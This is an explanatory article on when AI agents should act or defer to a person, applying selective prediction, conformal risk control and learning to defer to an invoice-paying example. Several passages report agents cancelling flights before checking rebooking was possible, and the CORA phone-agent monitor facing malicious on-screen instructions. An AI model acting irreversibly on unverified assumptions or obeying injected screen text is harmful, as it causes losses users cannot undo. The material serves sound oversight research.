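# When an AI agent should act and when it should hand off: selective prediction and learning to defer applied to actions

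## The choice between acting and handing off

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies when a model should decline to answer. Learning to defer, a related branch, studies when the model should pass a case to someone else, usually a person with information or training the model lacks. Researchers developed both for single predictions, such as reading a chest X-ray or assessing a loan application, where either the model or a human gives the answer.

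AI agents face a version of the same choice. Before sending an email, deleting a file or moving money, an agent can involve a person or go ahead on its own. If it never asks, all its mistakes take effect, but asking about every action saves nobody any work.

Deferral means any choice by the agent not to act alone. The agent may ask a question, request approval for a particular action, or give up the task. The person it defers to is the reviewer, though in some experiments a stronger model takes that role. When the reviewer takes over the work, the deferral is a handoff.

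### Agents, steps and trajectories

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the task is complete or the agent needs a person's input. In its example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, categorising the expense and filing it in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may have no record of what the cap is, and it can stop to ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

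A step is one pass through the loop, in which the agent takes an action, such as calling a software tool, and observes the result. The state is everything at that moment that affects what can happen next. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one task. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that passes uncertain steps from a small language model to a large one, uses the standard notation. At step t the agent observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. This continues until the agent succeeds or reaches the step limit, which was 50 in the paper's experiments.

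Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, compares the bank details with the company's records, and sends the money. A correct payment is worth 10 to the company. A wrong one, such as a payment to a forged account or for an invoice already settled, costs it 1,000. A person in the accounts department can review any payment before it goes out.

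### What an action does that a prediction does not

If a classifier labels a forged invoice "genuine", a clerk still has to release the money. If an agent that pays invoices makes the same mistake, the money is gone. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's informational failures, where the user can notice the error and discard the output, from an agent's operational failures, whose effects outlast the conversation.

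An action also changes the starting point for every later step. After a payment, for example, the bank balance is lower and the purchase order is closed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an unverified assumption at an early step also carries forward, until the agent is relying on a series of guesses. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that is told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. They reported this accurately, but the traveller was left without a flight. The models could have checked availability before cancelling without doing any harm.

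The choice also depends on whether the action can be undone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days. Deleting it permanently is a different act, even though the instruction is the same. Pochampally tested ten models on twelve pairs of scenarios intended to differ only in whether the action could be undone. Models chose to act less often when it could not, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. The size of that effect is uncertain, because a later check found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

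Most of an agent's steps are harmless in this respect. Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that change the state of the world, which they call commit tools. Only commit tools can do direct harm in their set-up. The invoice agent opens documents and compares account numbers many times for each transfer it makes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined roughly a million tool calls from the company's customers and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls one at a time, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations. Even if accurate, the 0.8% is a share of calls, not of potential losses. In the invoice example, the whole potential loss of 1,000 comes from one step in a long trajectory.

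Liu and colleagues tested how well 17 models recognize when to hold back. They built 263 pairs of tasks, in which one task was safe to carry out and its twin contained a single planted reason to stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Always acting or always refusing would score zero on this measure, so the models could tell the cases apart to some degree, though far from reliably.

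### Loss, calibration and regret

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. For the invoice agent, a wrong payment has a loss of 1,000 and a correct one has a loss of −10, meaning a gain of 10.

The probability of error is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, given what the agent has observed so far. It might be one in a thousand for an invoice that matches the order to the cent and comes from a supplier the company has used for ten years. It is much higher if that supplier has just announced a new bank account by email.

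Expected loss combines the two, by weighting each possible loss by its probability. If p is the probability that a payment is wrong, then the expected loss from making it is

1,000p − 10(1 − p) = 1,010p − 10.

At p = 0.5% this comes to −4.95, a gain of about 5 per payment. At p = 2% it is 10.20, a loss, so an agent that pays 98 out of 100 invoices correctly still loses the company money on average.

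All of this depends on the agent having a usable estimate of p. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it puts the probability of error at 2% for each of 5,000 invoices, about 100 of them should turn out to be wrong. If 200 are wrong, the true expected loss per payment is 30.40, three times the loss implied by the agent's estimates. Language models often underestimate their chance of error in this way. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they cannot solve, although training them on their own successes and failures helped considerably. They tested the models on mathematics and science questions, not on actions.

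An estimate can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 2% of a company's invoices are faulty, an agent that gives every invoice a 2% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which ones to send for review.

"Calibrate" also has a related second use. To calibrate a threshold is to set it using held-out data, meaning cases that weren't used to build the system. For example, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran their small model on 100 practice tasks, recorded its uncertainty at every step, and chose the threshold that would have produced the number of calls to the large model they were willing to pay for. The invoice company could do the same with last quarter's invoices.

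That procedure makes sense only if the old cases resemble the new ones, a requirement usually formalized as exchangeability. Calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. In the invoice example, last quarter's invoices would not be exchangeable with next quarter's if half the suppliers changed banks in January. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences.

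Regret is how much more a learned policy loses than the best policy would if it had the unknown quantities from the start. Suppose the invoice agent starts with no information about which suppliers send faulty invoices, and loses 30,000 over a year while learning. The best policy with the true fault rates would have lost 18,000 that year. The regret is therefore 12,000, and better learning could not have avoided the other 18,000.

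### Decisions in sequence

The standard mathematical description of a chain of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a loss for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The best policy has the lowest expected loss summed over the whole trajectory, so an action with a low immediate loss can still be a bad choice because of where it leads. For the invoice agent, the state includes the open invoices, the bank balance and the payments already made, and the actions include paying, looking things up and deferring to the accounts department. The agent cannot observe the whole state, since a forged account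 number looks much like a real one. A model with a partly hidden state is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses one to describe the surroundings of a robot that follows spoken or written instructions.

### From the reject option to agents

C. K. Chow studied machines that may refuse to answer in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out an optimal rule, which rejects a case when the probability of error is too high, and the general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it rejects. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons to reject a case, a distinction later work has kept. The case may be ambiguous, as when two purchase orders fit one invoice equally well, or it may be unlike anything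 in the training data.

Chow assumed the underlying probabilities were fully known. In practice, a learner has only a finite set of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* what gain in accuracy a learner can guarantee from those examples alone by answering fewer cases. They adopted the term selective classification, and a large literature followed.

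None of this work dealt much with the person who receives the rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant penalty for a rejection with the loss that the human decision-maker would actually incur, and named the approach learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave it a firmer theoretical basis with a method that trains a classifier together with a second function, the rejector, which assigns each case to the model or to the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reviews later extensions to several experts at once, experts absent from training, and time series.

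Deferral reached language-model agents in 2023, when Ren and colleagues tested it on a robot. A person might tell the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot's language model proposes several next steps, a statistical test discards the implausible ones, and if more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose. This reduced human help by 10 to 24% compared with the alternatives they tried. In 2026, Piatrashyn and colleagues applied deferral to individual steps of text-based household and maze tasks, handing off to a larger model instead of a person. Deferring about 15% of steps was enough to match the results of using the larger model throughout.

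### What the classification theory assumes

The older theory is simple because it lets a system decide each case separately, by comparing the expected loss of answering with the expected loss of deferring. Four assumptions make that possible.

Work on selective prediction, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener's, assumes that cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution. For the invoice agent, this means that whether the forty-first invoice is faulty doesn't depend on the fortieth or on what the agent did about it.

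Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as a fixed black box, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most systems in the field still do. This assumes that the reviewer's accuracy may depend on the kind of case but not on the time of day or the workload. The accounts clerk may be excellent at spotting duplicate invoices and poor at spotting forged ones, but the clerk's chance of being right about any given kind of invoice stays the same from nine in the morning to five in the afternoon, whether there are three reviews that day or three hundred.

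*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) defines the older setting, rejection learning or selective classification, by its constant cost of deferral. In learning to defer, the cost can vary because it includes the loss from the reviewer's mistakes, which differs from case to case. When Madras and colleagues add a separate charge for deferring, however, that charge is also constant. A constant charge means that every review is assumed to cost the company the same amount, however long the queue and however urgently the supplier needs the money.

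Learning to defer, as Mou and colleagues describe it, relies on knowing the right answer, because each training example contains an input, the expert's prediction and the true label. For the invoice agent, somebody would have to establish whether each past payment was correct and whether paying each unpaid invoice would have been correct.

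## The reject option, risk and coverage

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule applies to a classifier that loses 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one, a scheme known as 0-1 loss. Refusing to answer costs it c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p(y | x) be the probability that case x belongs to class y. If the classifier answers y, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x), and under 0-1 loss that is also its expected loss. Its best answer is the most probable class, with an expected loss of 1 − max p(y | x). Refusing always costs c, so refusing is cheaper when 1 − max p(y | x) > c, or equivalently when

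max p(y | x) < 1 − c.

The deferral threshold p\*, the probability of error above which deferring is better than acting, is therefore c. If the invoice agent only labels invoices as genuine or faulty, and the company considers a wrong label fifty times as bad as a refusal, then c = 0.02. The agent should refuse to label an invoice when the more likely label has a probability below 98%. With two classes, the more likely label always has a probability of at least one half, so the rule never rejects anything once c reaches 0.5.

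Chow's rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2 a classifier only has to determine whether a probability exceeds 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But an error that moves a case across the threshold changes the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

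Somebody also has to choose c, the penalty for a refusal. A company may find it easier to say how many mistakes it will tolerate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this version of the problem, in which the goal is to accept as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted cases below a target.

### Risk and coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The first gives the answer, and g(x) is the probability of accepting case x, which in most systems is simply 0 or 1. Coverage is the average of g over all cases:

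φ = E[g(X)].

Selective risk is the average loss among the accepted cases. With ℓ for the loss,

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ.

Suppose the invoice agent labels ten invoices and ranks them by confidence. The table shows what happens as the company lowers the threshold and accepts one more label at a time.

| Coverage | Confidence of the last label accepted | That label | Selective risk | Wrong and accepted, as a share of all ten |
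|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.97 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.95 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.92 | wrong | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.90 | right | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.85 | right | 17% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.80 | right | 14% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.70 | wrong | 25% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.62 | right | 22% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.55 | wrong | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the fourth column) against coverage (the first). Selective risk is zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% with the first mistake, falls to 14% as more correct answers are accepted, and ends at 30%, the error rate of an agent that never refuses. The last column shows the joint risk, the probability that a case is both accepted and wrong, which never falls as coverage increases. Selective risk can fall because it is the probability that a case is wrong given that it was accepted.

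El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much coverage is left if the classifier must never be wrong. They assumed that at least one candidate rule is perfect. The classifier can then answer only where all the candidate rules that fit its training data give the same answer. With finitely many candidates, the guaranteed upper bound on the share of cases it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many, even if all are linear, the classifier must reject everything under some data distributions.

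Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. For the ten invoices it is about 0.153. The mistake in fourth place contributes 0.110 of that and the mistake in last place only 0.010, because an early mistake counts at every later level of coverage and counts most when the denominator is small. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the general weight on an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. This weight grows without limit toward the top of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this is excessive and averages the joint risk instead. The result for the ten invoices is 0.11, with the three mistakes contributing 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01.

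Either average covers many thresholds that nobody would use, whereas a deployed system runs at one. Scores taken at a single threshold can also mislead. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. They therefore compare methods at the same coverage. When they did this for a model trained to abstain, it chose when to abstain no better, on average, than a strong external confidence score with a threshold. Its remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

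### Setting the threshold from a finite sample

The true risk-coverage curve is unknown and has to be estimated from a sample. If a company tests a threshold on old invoices and finds one mistake among 100 accepted labels, the observed error rate is 1%, but an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7%. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the company would need at least 299 accepted labels with no mistakes.

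Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used such upper limits to find a threshold that meets, with high probability, a risk level chosen by the user. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their method reached almost 60% coverage while guaranteeing, with 99.9% probability, that the right label was missing from the classifier's top five guesses in at most 2% of accepted cases. The guarantee holds on average, not for each kind of case. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded the allowed risk in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups shifted. Separate thresholds for each group largely fixed this on one of two benchmarks, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

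Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced, gives a different guarantee with a simpler calculation. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For each of n calibration cases, Lᵢ(λ) is the loss at that setting. It must never exceed some maximum B, and it must never increase as λ rises. At each λ, the user computes the average calibration loss R̂ₙ(λ), then adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B. The method picks the least cautious setting that still meets the target α:

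λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n / (n + 1)) · R̂ₙ(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Suppose the loss is 1 for a label that is both wrong and accepted and 0 otherwise, and α is 1%. With 999 calibration invoices, the company can lower its threshold until nine wrong labels are accepted, since those nine plus the imaginary mistake make ten in a thousand. With fewer than 99 invoices, the imaginary mistake alone exceeds 1%, so the agent must refuse every invoice.

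The proof compares λ̂, the setting the real procedure chooses, with the setting the company could choose if it already knew the loss on the next case. That setting, λ′, is the least cautious one at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The real procedure uses the largest possible loss for the next case, so λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. Because caution never increases the loss, the loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ′. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average, which is at most α. Without exchangeability, the next case could come from a harder population than the other n, and its expected loss could exceed that average.

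*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee also averages over the calibration data, as well as the next case, so a company with an unlucky calibration set can end up above its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a 10% target for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits probably exceeded 10%.

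### CORA: one phone action at a time

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a mobile phone. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing. Before the phone carries out the action, a second model, the Guardian, gives it a risk score s between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If s is at or below a threshold τ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or stopping. Another rule, Goal-Lock, keeps the user's original instruction fixed and treats any text on the screen as untrusted, so that a pop-up can't change the agent's instructions.

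The loss for a proposed action is

L(τ) = harm × [s ≤ τ],

where harm is 1 or 0 and the bracket is 1 if the system executes the action. Raising τ makes the system less cautious, so the formula runs the other way round from the one above: CORA takes the largest τ for which (number of harmful executed actions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Feng and colleagues trained the Guardian on 1,588 examples and built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, to test the system. Phone-Harm has 150 benign tasks and 150 in which something can go wrong. In a third of these risky tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, the screen contains a malicious instruction, and in the rest, the agent is prone to a mistake such as tapping a one-tap purchase button. Each step has its own harm label, based only on what was visible at the time.

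On the 150 risky tasks, CORA executed 79.8% of steps, and harmful executed steps made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed ones. AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard, executed 44.4% of steps, and its harmful executed steps made up 3.58% of all steps and 6.42% of executed ones. CORA therefore caused slightly more harm per step, counting all steps, but executed far more of them. Its interventions were well targeted, since the Diagnostician intervened on 19.23% of steps in the risky tasks and 0.42% in the benign ones. On 20 ordinary phone tasks from another benchmark, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, a difference too small to show much.

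The comparison with other systems needs caution. Feng and colleagues call the share of steps executed the "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't measure whether goals were achieved. Some of the numbers also contradict their definitions. For the GPT-5 agent, the reported harm rate is 0.34% among executed steps and 0.40% among all steps, but the first rate can't be lower than the second because it divides the same count by a smaller number.

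These results don't test the guarantee either, because the Phone-Harm tasks were written independently of the calibration data and are not exchangeable with it. A separate experiment on 1,075 held-out actions comes closer to testing it. With a 5% budget, CORA chose τ = 0.952, executed 89.95% of actions and had an executed-harm rate of 2.42%, which is surprisingly far below the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that a calibration set of that size should bring the expected loss to within about 0.2 percentage points of the budget if the scores vary smoothly. Perhaps many risky actions had almost the same score, or the held-out actions were easier than the calibration ones.

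### Harm per proposed action and harm per executed action

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". The formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, the Guardian lets 500 through, and 10 of those are harmful. The loss averages 10 / 1,000, exactly 1%, but 2% of the actions the agent took on its own were harmful. In general,

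P(harmful | executed) = P(harmful and executed) / P(executed),

so a bound of α on the joint risk allows a conditional risk of up to α divided by coverage. A 1% bound allows 10% harm among executed actions at 10% coverage. At 1% coverage, every executed action could be harmful.

In CORA's held-out experiment, the gap is small because coverage is high, so 2.42% of proposed actions is about 2.7% of executed ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports larger gaps for a different method that controls risk over all cases. With a target of 10%, the risk over all cases was 4.2% on synthetic data, but the risk among accepted cases was 14.7%. On medical exam questions, the two risks were 12.8% and 20.6%.

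The joint risk is still worth controlling, because multiplying it by the number of proposals and the cost of a mistake gives the total damage the invoice company pays for. The conditional risk matters to someone deciding how far to trust a payment that nobody reviewed. Both risks can stay low even when an agent gets rare, serious actions wrong, because most of its actions are harmless. If fewer than 1% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, the agent could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 1% budget if it did no other harm. A company could avoid this by calibrating on payments alone, but it would then need to collect far more data to get enough of them.

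Conformal risk control can't bound the conditional risk just by using a different loss. Its proof needs a loss that moves in only one direction as more cases are accepted, but the error rate among accepted cases falls when the next accepted answer is right and rises when it is wrong, as the ten invoices showed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a partial remedy. It assigns a loss of 1 to an accepted wrong answer, 0 to an accepted right one and α to a rejection. Keeping the average of this loss at or below α is equivalent to keeping the conditional error rate at or below α. The method then subtracts a safety margin from the target, based on how much the results change when one calibration case is left out. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs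 and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated margin was only 0.006. Accuracy among accepted cases was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it.

For agents, *CASEL* (2026) bounds the risk among actions the agent executes directly. In its simplest form, the bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the observed risk, where n is the number of executed calibration actions and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. A margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 15,000 such actions. Because actions in the same trajectory depend on one another, *CASEL* uses only one record from each, so this margin would require about 15,000 trajectories. The bound also applies only to single actions, and *G-CARB* (2026) proves that a small rate of harm per step can coexist with a large risk per task.

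### What happens to a rejected case

In Chow's rule, the penalty c covers all the consequences of a refusal. Some later work sets this penalty to zero, including *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which studies models that check scientific claims. Taken literally, Chow's rule would then reject every claim with any chance of error, so the paper has to limit abstention through a separate coverage requirement.

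CORA's loss is also zero for any action the Guardian withholds, even though the action may still go ahead, for instance if the user is asked to confirm it and taps "yes". Feng and colleagues report a second experiment with the same threshold of 0.952 and again 1,075 actions. Coverage was 93.30% instead of 89.95%, and executed harm was 5.67% instead of 2.42%, above the 5% budget. They don't explain the difference. The numbers would fit if the second experiment also counted actions that the Guardian withheld and the Diagnostician then released. In that case, the Diagnostician would have released about 3.4% of all actions, and nearly all of those would have been harmful. When they replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules, executed harm rose to 8.84% with the same Guardian and threshold.

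## Learning to defer to a fallible person

Learning to defer replaces Chow's constant penalty with the loss from the reviewer's mistakes. The reviewer's answer is final, so every deferral in this theory is a handoff. Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's version is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is constant, as it would be for a reviewer who never errs.

### The cost function and the optimal rule

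Let h(x) be the model's answer to case x, m the reviewer's answer and y the right answer. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Under 0-1 loss, the expected loss of the whole system is

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · (1(m ≠ y) + c₀)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and c₀ is a fixed charge for each deferral, such as the cost of the reviewer's time.

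The system can minimize this one case at a time. As in Chow's rule, answering has an expected loss of 1 − max p(y | x). Deferring has an expected loss of P(m ≠ y | x) + c₀. The optimal rule, usually called the Bayes-optimal rule, therefore defers when

P(m = y | x) − c₀ > max p(y | x).

With no fixed charge, the system should defer whenever the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right about this particular case.

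Suppose the invoice agent matches 95% of invoices to the right purchase order, while the accounts clerk matches 85% correctly. On a tenth of the invoices, two orders fit almost equally well, and the clerk is more accurate than the agent on those.

| Invoices | Share | Agent right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders fit | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| All others | 90% | 98.9% | 84.4% |
| Overall | 100% | 95% | 85% |

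If the agent defers only the ambiguous invoices, the system is right 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 90% = 98% of the time. Errors fall from 5% to 2%, even though the clerk is less accurate than the agent overall. This is called complementarity, and it requires the two to make their mistakes on different cases. The deferral rule does not use the clerk's overall accuracy. Deferring the ambiguous invoices is worthwhile as long as a review costs less than 30% as much as a wrong match (c₀ < 0.3).

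If the clerk were right about only 55% of the ambiguous invoices, deferring them would lower the system's accuracy to 94.5%. A rule based on the agent's confidence alone would defer them anyway. Madras and colleagues give a medical example in which a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse. The model should then answer despite its uncertainty.

### Training the model and the rejector together

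Nobody knows these probabilities, so the system has to learn from examples that each contain a case, the right answer and the reviewer's answer. The loss above is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps, so researchers replace it with a smoother function called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule.

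Madras and colleagues train two neural networks, one that answers and one that gives a probability of deferring. The training loss averages the model's loss and the reviewer's loss, weighted by that probability. Cases that usually go to the reviewer therefore count for little in training the model, which can specialize in the rest. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this kind of loss, extended to more than two classes, is not consistent. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it produced a system that never deferred. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant, so deferring only raised the training loss.

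Their alternative treats deferral as one more class. With K possible labels, the network has K + 1 outputs, which a softmax function turns into positive shares q that add up to 1. Writing q⊥ for the share given to deferral, the loss on one example is

L = −log q_y(x) − 1(m = y) · log q⊥(x).

The first term falls as the network puts more weight on the right label. The second term, which applies only if the reviewer was right, falls as the network puts more weight on deferral. The system defers when q⊥ is at least as large as every label's share.

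To see why this is consistent, let a be the probability that the reviewer is right about case x. The expected loss is then

−Σ p(y | x) · log q_y − a · log q⊥.

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + a, and such a sum is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight:

q_y = p(y | x) / (1 + a) and q⊥ = a / (1 + a).

All the shares have the same denominator, so picking the largest one follows the optimal rule. For an ambiguous invoice with probabilities of 60% and 40% for the two orders and a 90% chance that the clerk is right, the shares are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, so the agent defers.

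A simpler approach is to train the model in the usual way, train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare that probability with the first model's confidence. This is also consistent, and joint training only sometimes improves on it. With 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70.12% accuracy and separate training reached 62.33%. On about 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, with a simulated reviewer, the two were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%. A loss with a better theoretical guarantee can also be the worse choice for a small model. In a synthetic test where the model was too simple to fit all the data, the consistent loss did no better than separate training, while a modified loss that dropped the first term wherever the reviewer was right did 6.4 points better. The modified loss let the model specialize fully,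 but it isn't consistent.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found another problem. Rearranging the formula for q⊥ gives the network's implied estimate that the reviewer is right:

a = q⊥ / (1 − q⊥).

Nothing in the training keeps q⊥ below one half, and at q⊥ = 0.6 the estimate is 150%. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated expert, 39.4% of test images had estimates above 100%. Their remedy is to train K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for whether the reviewer is right. With φ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and g for the raw outputs, the loss is

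φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_y′) + φ(±g⊥),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels y′ and the last sign is plus if the reviewer was right and minus if not. The estimate that the reviewer is right becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−g⊥)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The average gap between estimated and observed accuracy was 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the softmax version after capping its estimates at 100%, and the system's overall accuracy was at least comparable. A bad estimate does no harm if the comparison between model and reviewer still comes out the right way. But a company that charges for each review needs to know how much better the reviewer is, so it needs the probability itself.

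### Deferral rules for a fixed model

Many companies build agents on another company's language model, which they can't retrain. Even where retraining is possible, it can be prohibitively expensive, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. Post-hoc methods leave the model as it is and learn only when to defer. For a fixed model, the optimal rule defers when the expected loss of the model's answer exceeds that of the reviewer's by at least c₀. This holds for any loss, including the invoice agent's, which is 1,000 for a wrong payment and −10 for a correct one.

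*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason to separate the two stages. When c₀ is above zero, both joint losses spread some weight over all the wrong labels. With 100 labels and a c₀ of 0.1, a label that is certain to be right gets a share of only 0.10 on cases the expert gets wrong, and each wrong label gets 0.009. A network trained on limited data can easily confuse labels with such close shares. In the paper's experiments, the classifier became less accurate even on its own training data as c₀ rose.

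They propose two post-hoc methods. Threshold correction estimates the model's probability of error and the reviewer's, then defers when the first is at least as large as the second plus c₀. The company can change the charge later without training anything again. The other method, rejector training, freezes the model and trains a separate function r on the loss

1(h(x) ≠ y) · φ(r(x)) + (1(m ≠ y) + c₀) · φ(−r(x)).

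The first term raises r where the model was wrong, and the second lowers it where deferring led to a high loss. The system defers when r is positive. At the optimum, this happens when the model's expected loss is more than half the sum of the expected losses from the model and from deferring. For an ambiguous invoice with no fixed charge, the model's share of that sum is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, so the system defers.

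Both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates on three image collections, especially when the system deferred few cases. The expert in these tests was trained on only some of the classes. Threshold correction did slightly better than rejector training on the images. Rejector training did better on synthetic data, where the model was too simple to give good probabilities.

If an agent's model can't be retrained, training a rejector is probably the better starting point. An agent's actions, such as the wording of an email, seldom come from a fixed list of labels with a probability for each. Training the rejector requires only a record of whether the agent's past actions and the reviewer's decisions were right. Threshold correction suits an agent that already has reliable confidence estimates, particularly if the cost of review changes often. For fixed models, *No Need for Learning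 to Defer?* (2025) proposes a third option, which uses conformal prediction and requires no training.

Sometimes the agent's own uncertainty is enough to decide when to defer. Piatrashyn and colleagues use only the small model's uncertainty to decide when to call the large one, which makes sense if the large model is better nearly everywhere. Narasimhan and colleagues found confidence thresholds competitive when the expert was accurate on all classes, but much worse when the expert was a specialist and received many cases outside its specialty. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) adds that a learned rule may be no different from a confidence threshold if the second model's performance is hard to predict from the first model's outputs.

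### What only the reviewer knows

A model is ideally calibrated if, for every input x, its predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities given x. No predictor that uses only x can be more accurate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains how a person can still do better by using information z that the model never receives.

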